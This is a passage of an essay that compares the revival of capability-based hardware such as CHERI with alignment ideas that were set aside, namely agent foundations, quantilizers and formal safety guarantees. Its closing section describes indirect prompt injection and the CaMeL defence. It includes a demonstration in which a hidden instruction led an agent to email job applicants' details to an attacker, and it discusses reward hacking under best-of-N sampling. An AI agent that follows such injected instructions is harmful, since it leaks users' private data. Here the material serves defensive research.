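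The Magic Number Machine, CAL-TSS and the Rekursiv ran out of money. Intel kept paying for the 432 through years of delays, but the machine still failed. Sponsors also tend to withdraw when a project is late or has no customers, so lost funding is often a result of the other causes. It matters most for the projects that ended before anyone could learn much from them, such as the Magic Number Machine at Chicago.

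### Whether capabilities lost a hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea can also look like a failure because it does not suit them. Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had the key algorithms by the 1980s, but the networks became widespread only in the 2010s, after people began training them on graphics processors designed for video games.

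Capabilities fit this description in part. By 1990, the available software was written in C for processors without tags, and a capability machine had to compete at running it. But nobody was making tagged processors for another market, the way Nvidia made graphics chips for games, so CHERI's developers had to build their own. They were lucky in the tools they had. Reconfigurable chips let a university group change a processor without manufacturing a new one each time, and FreeBSD and LLVM gave them an operating system and a compiler they were free to modify.

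The hardware lottery is a weaker explanation for the machines that failed because of their own flaws. The 432 was slow even with software written for it, and much of that slowness had nothing to do with capabilities. Hooker's idea also depends on comparing what happened with what would have happened with different hardware, which nobody can do.

### Ranking the causes

The evidence supports roughly this order, with the most important cause at the top:

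1. **C, Unix and fast conventional processors.** Together they set the terms on which any new processor had to compete. They account for the lack of successors in the 1980s and for much of the neglect afterwards.
2. **Little demand for protection inside a program.** Chip makers could have afforded tags by the 1990s, but had no customers asking for them.
3. **No practical way to combine capabilities with existing C code.** This would have hindered anyone who tried between about 1990 and 2014, though few did.
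4. **Flaws in particular designs.** They explain why CAL-TSS and the 432 failed, but not why nobody built a better version soon afterwards.
5. **The cost of memory and logic.** It constrained the machines of the 1970s and mattered much less later.
6. **Lost funding.** It ended individual projects, usually after something else had gone wrong.

The ranking is more certain in the lower half of this list, because the System/38 and the 432 are direct counterexamples to cost and funding as general explanations. The first two causes are hard to separate. If customers had demanded memory safety in 1990, chip makers might have found a way to add it to a RISC processor that ran C, in which case weak demand belongs at the top. The third cause could also be more important than it looks, since there were too few attempts to show what would have stopped others. The 432 may have done more harm than its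 rank suggests if its reputation discouraged people from trying again. That is plausible, but none of these accounts measures it.

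## What the case implies for alignment ideas that were set aside

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what the people responsible for them intend, even when nobody can check every action. A set-aside alignment idea is one that lost most of its researchers or funding without anyone refuting it. Capability hardware was in much the same position in 1990, and its return gives some reason to look at these ideas again. How strong that reason is depends on what the ideas are and why people stopped working on them.

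### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is mathematical research into what an agent is and how it should reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, made this its main focus in 2013. One problem in the field is that standard theories treat an agent as separate from the world it acts on. A real AI is a program running on a computer inside that world, alongside other programs that may be trying to predict it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the difficulties this causes.

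MIRI moved towards engineering in 2017 and later towards public communication and policy. In its January 2024 strategy update, it said it had become more pessimistic that technical research would succeed in time. In its June 2024 newsletter, it announced that it was parting ways with its agent foundations team. In the discussion that followed, a commenter writing on MIRI's behalf said its leaders no longer had enough hope in the work to keep supporting it, though the commenter still considered it worthwhile. A new network applied for funding for several former team members and received relatively little.

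The field is small but active. Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes plans for a conference of about 35 people in March 2026. ILIAD, a broader conference on alignment theory, was expected to draw 150 to 200 people in August.

Researchers have also found another use for some of the mathematics. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every world a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer can run AIXI, so none of the worlds it considers contains another AIXI. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues got around this with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that use the same device. At Google, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues built on that work in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) to define agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's.

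Their agents cooperate in a case where classical game theory recommends defection. Two copies of one AI must each decide whether to cooperate, and each would gain by defecting, whatever the other did. An agent that models itself as part of the world expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. This work does revive an idea that was set aside, but its purpose is cooperation between agents, and copies of an AI that cooperate readily aren't necessarily easier for people to control.

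### Quantilizers

An AI that always takes the highest-scoring action will exploit any mistake in how its designers defined the score. If they ask it to make money on the stock market, it may find a method that crashes the market. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the quantilizer, an alternative proposed by the institute's Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take, ranks those actions by score, and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%.

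If the quantilizer uses the top fraction *q*, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected harm of any kind therefore rises by at most the same factor, including kinds the designers never thought of. Suppose a person would take a disastrous action one time in 10,000. If the disastrous actions score highest, a maximiser takes one every time, but a top-1% quantilizer does so at most one time in 100. *When to use quantilization* goes through Taylor's proof that, for a given limit on this factor, no other rule achieves a higher expected score.

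Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly at repeated decisions. A 1% risk per decision becomes a 63% risk over 100 independent decisions, whereas the person's risk would still be only about 1%. The guarantee is useless if the base distribution is dangerous, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where "trusted" distributions are supposed to come from. These two problems are the most likely reasons that work on quantilizers slowed, but nobody seems to have recorded a decision to stop.

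In 2025, Arb Research's yearly review of technical AI safety still listed work on AI that settles for a good enough result. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses related design choices and notes that developers had not tested most of them in frontier systems.

One common technique, however, best-of-*N* sampling, comes close to quantilizing. A language model writes *N* responses, and a second model picks the one it scores highest. No response becomes more than *N* times as likely as it was from the language model alone, so best-of-100 sampling has the same limit as a top-1% quantilizer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) warns that this still allows reward hacking, in which a response earns a high score without being good, and proposes lowering the scores of atypical responses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) surveys other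 methods that keep a model close to a trusted reference version.

### Formal safety guarantees

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", in which developers would write a mathematical model of the world and a precise definition of safe behaviour, then prove that an AI's output meets the definition. Arb Research describes one version as a gatekeeper that stands between a potentially dangerous AI and its users and lets through only provably safe actions.

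This idea has hardly been set aside. Arb Research names several organisations working on it, including ARIA, a British government research funder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes specification and verification among its topics. But the formal methods behind it have been out of favour with most programmers for decades, because proofs take a lot of work and it is hard to specify what a program should do. It is even harder to specify what an AI should do in the open world.

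*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that verifying agent safety is also limited in principle. It models an agent as a program that writes other programs, runs them and reads the results, and it calls a run unsafe if the agent ever requests a forbidden program. For any program *p*, there could be an agent that runs *p* and makes a forbidden request once *p* finishes. A method that could judge every agent could therefore also determine whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

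This rules out a universal test for agents, but it doesn't rule out a safe design for a particular agent. The Morello proofs cover every program an attacker might write, without anyone having to predict what those programs will do, because the processor limits what they can do. A gatekeeper would limit an agent in the same way.

### The argument by analogy

The case for returning to such ideas has five steps:

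1. A sound idea can fall out of use for reasons that have little to do with its merits.
2. Those reasons can disappear.
3. People can then benefit only if somebody has preserved the idea and somebody thinks to look at it again.
4. Some set-aside alignment ideas are in the position that capabilities were in.
5. Alignment researchers should therefore preserve these ideas and review them periodically.

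The history of capabilities supports the claim that outside conditions can make a sound idea fail, though some of the early machines also had serious faults. It clearly shows that those conditions can change. The evidence on the value of preserving earlier work is more mixed. CHERI's designers could draw on people who had worked on the earlier systems, but they still had to work out how to fit capabilities to C, which they could not have learned from any of the old machines.

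The comparison with alignment is the weakest step in the argument. By 1980, researchers had run real programs on several capability machines and timed them. Agent foundations has produced nothing comparable, and the main evidence for quantilizers is a theorem. These alignment ideas may have gone unrefuted only because nobody has tested them.

Still, the conclusion holds even if the analogy is loose, because preserving an idea takes little work. Writing down what researchers learned might take a few weeks, whereas CHERI took 12 years to reach a fast chip, and the programme behind that chip cost £187 million. A small chance that an idea will be revived would justify writing it down, but not an investment on that scale.

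### How often abandoned ideas come back

People tell the story of capabilities only because the idea returned, so CHERI is a biased example. To judge the odds that an idea set aside will return, we need a list drawn up before the outcome was known. Butler Lampson, who had worked on CAL-TSS, made one for a 1999 talk. *Computer Systems Research* sorts 23 ideas into nine that had worked, five that might, and nine under the heading "No (Not Yet?)", which include capabilities. Lampson (2006) repeated the exercise and left all nine in that last group.

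This table gives a rough judgement of where those nine stand in 2026:

| Idea | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Remote procedure calls | In general use |
| Distributed computing | In general use, as cloud services |
| Advanced type systems | Partly revived, for example in Rust |
| Functional programming | Partly revived, as features of mainstream languages |
| Formal methods | Partly revived, in chip design and mathematics |
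| Capabilities | Partly revived, in CHERI |
| Persistent objects | Not revived |
| Software engineering, security | Too broad to score |

Of the seven that can be scored, two have clearly succeeded and four have partly returned. The revival rate is 29% if only the clear successes count and 86% if the partial returns do too. Lampson's judgements could also be wrong in the other direction. In 2006 he moved RISC from "maybe" to "no", yet nearly every phone now has a RISC processor.

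Neither percentage applies to alignment ideas. Lampson listed whole fields that thousands of people had worked on and that were famous enough for him to remember, whereas a quantilizer is one proposal from one paper. Most ideas that small disappear without being counted, so their revival rate is probably far lower than 29%.

### A moving problem and a shorter wait

Memory errors hardly changed while capabilities were out of favour, and CHERI stops the same kind of overflow that the Morris worm used. AI systems have changed much more. Taylor's paper was about agents that rank actions by an explicit measure of utility. Today's agents are language models that first learn to predict human writing and then learn by trial and error to score well on tasks.

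A model trained only to imitate people is now a plausible source for the base distribution that quantilizers lacked in 2015, although people also write harmful things. But repeated risk is now a worse problem for quantilizers, because an agent that works for days makes thousands of decisions. Agent foundations should stay relevant longer, since its researchers look for results that hold for any kind of agent, but such general results give developers less guidance about the particular systems they are building.

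Alignment researchers may not have forty years to wait, either. In 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when artificial general intelligence would arrive. Their median forecast was nine years, or about 2032, and their mean was 14.6 years. The poll is now old and covers a single organisation, but only its outlier, at 52 years, would allow a gap as long as the one between the two generations of capability hardware.

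If the median is right, a revival as slow as CHERI's would come too late, and a review once a decade might also come too late. The ideas most worth reviving would be those researchers can try on existing models within a year or two. A short deadline also makes work on old ideas harder to justify, because the same people could be improving methods that already work on current systems.

### Whether AI labour shortens the wait

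AI might do much of the work that these ideas have lacked, but how much it helps will probably depend on how easily its work can be checked. A proof checker such as Isabelle/HOL, which the Morello proofs used, can check each step a model writes, while the results of a training experiment are slow and expensive to get and easy to misread. AI should therefore help most with formal guarantees, where a main obstacle has been the shortage of people to write proofs. It should also help prove theorems in agent foundations. It will help less with choosing the right definitions, since no program can check whether a formal definition of "safe" matches what people mean by it.

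One commenter on MIRI's newsletter wanted agent foundations kept going so that it would be ready if AI-assisted research took off. That is a better reason to keep it going than the hope that funders will change their minds. However, AI also speeds up the development of more capable AI, so it may reduce the time available for the research as much as the time needed to do it.

### CaMeL and the confused deputy

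Capabilities have already influenced the security of AI agents. An agent that reads email and web pages for a user can encounter instructions hidden by an attacker, such as an order to forward private files. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, is an example of Hardy's confused deputy problem, because the agent acts with the user's authority and can't reliably tell whose instructions it is following.

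Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a defence named CaMeL in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting, and an attacker has posted a false address there:

1. A privileged language model, which sees the user's request but not the messages, writes a short program: read the channel, extract the address, send the message.
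2. An interpreter runs the program. It labels the channel's messages with their source and with who may read them.
3. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, extracts the address. An attacker can trick it into returning the wrong one, but cannot add a step to the program.
4. The address inherits the label of the messages it came from. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the label against a security policy, which might forbid sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources.

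CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they resemble the capabilities in CAP or CHERI less than the name suggests. A CHERI capability gives its holder the right to use something, whereas a CaMeL label only restricts what the interpreter will do with a value, much like the secrecy levels that Karger and Boebert wanted to enforce.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in a standard test, AgentDojo, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted that test for teams of agents and made 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement. Multi-CaMeL is their extended version. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

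| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On a separate set of professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. For GPT-5.5, the tests showed a substantial loss in task success and no gain in security, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks have succeeded against every frontier model tested. They ran these tests without any security policies, so the results are good evidence for keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans, but they do not show how much the policy checks on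 labelled data add.

The few attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, one agent read a database of job applicants in which an attacker had hidden an instruction. A coordinating agent then included a summary of the data in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also followed the hidden instruction and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker, even though every agent had followed CaMeL's rules. Multi-CaMeL fixes this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, which resembles Miller and colleagues' answer to Boebert.

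Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL also has no natural way to enforce a rule such as "close every incident ticket before you finish", because it checks one action at a time as the program runs. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program against such rules before running it. This is a working example of the formal guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues want, but for a program of a few lines rather than an entire AI.

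CaMeL also assumes that the privileged model is trying to carry out the user's request. If that model has harmful aims, it can write a harmful program, and CaMeL will block only the actions that a policy forbids. Alignment researchers can build on CaMeL as a security measure, but it doesn't solve the central problem of alignment.

### What researchers can do now

**Record why work stopped and what would justify restarting it.** Wilkes and Needham published a frank account of what went wrong with CAP, and Lampson and Sturgis did the same for CAL-TSS. Intel's 432 shows what can happen otherwise, since it was easy to blame capabilities for its slowness until Colwell measured the causes. For the three alignment ideas, a record might start like this:

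| Idea | Probable reason that work slowed | Reason to look again |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Its main sponsor expected too little time | AI can do much of the mathematics |
| Quantilizers | No trusted base distribution; risk builds up over many decisions | A model whose ordinary behaviour is demonstrably safe; a useful limit on risk over long tasks |
| Formal guarantees | Proofs took too much work; safety is hard to define | Cheap machine-checked proofs; an accepted definition of safety for one narrow use |

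Someone has to notice when conditions like these are met. Arb Research does part of this in its annual review, which also tracks ideas that did not work out, but it spends only about two hours on each entry.

**Researchers should keep a working prototype.** A small program could measure how much usefulness quantilizers give up on a current model, which a paper can't do. It would sample 100 responses, pick one at random from the ten highest-scoring, and compare the results with best-of-100 on tasks where the scoring is known to be faulty. Researchers would need to rerun it on new models every year or so, which coding agents now make easy.

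Alignment methods should allow gradual adoption. Hybrid code let CHERI's developers convert software in stages. CaMeL has a similar advantage because it works with existing language models without retraining, though developers must document the format of each tool's output in advance. A method that requires a company to replace its whole training process will face the same resistance that capability machines met from owners of C programs. But with gradual adoption, protection can fail wherever a converted part meets an unconverted one. The attack on the job applicants' data succeeded even though every agent used CaMeL, so developers need to test both the parts and the connections between them.
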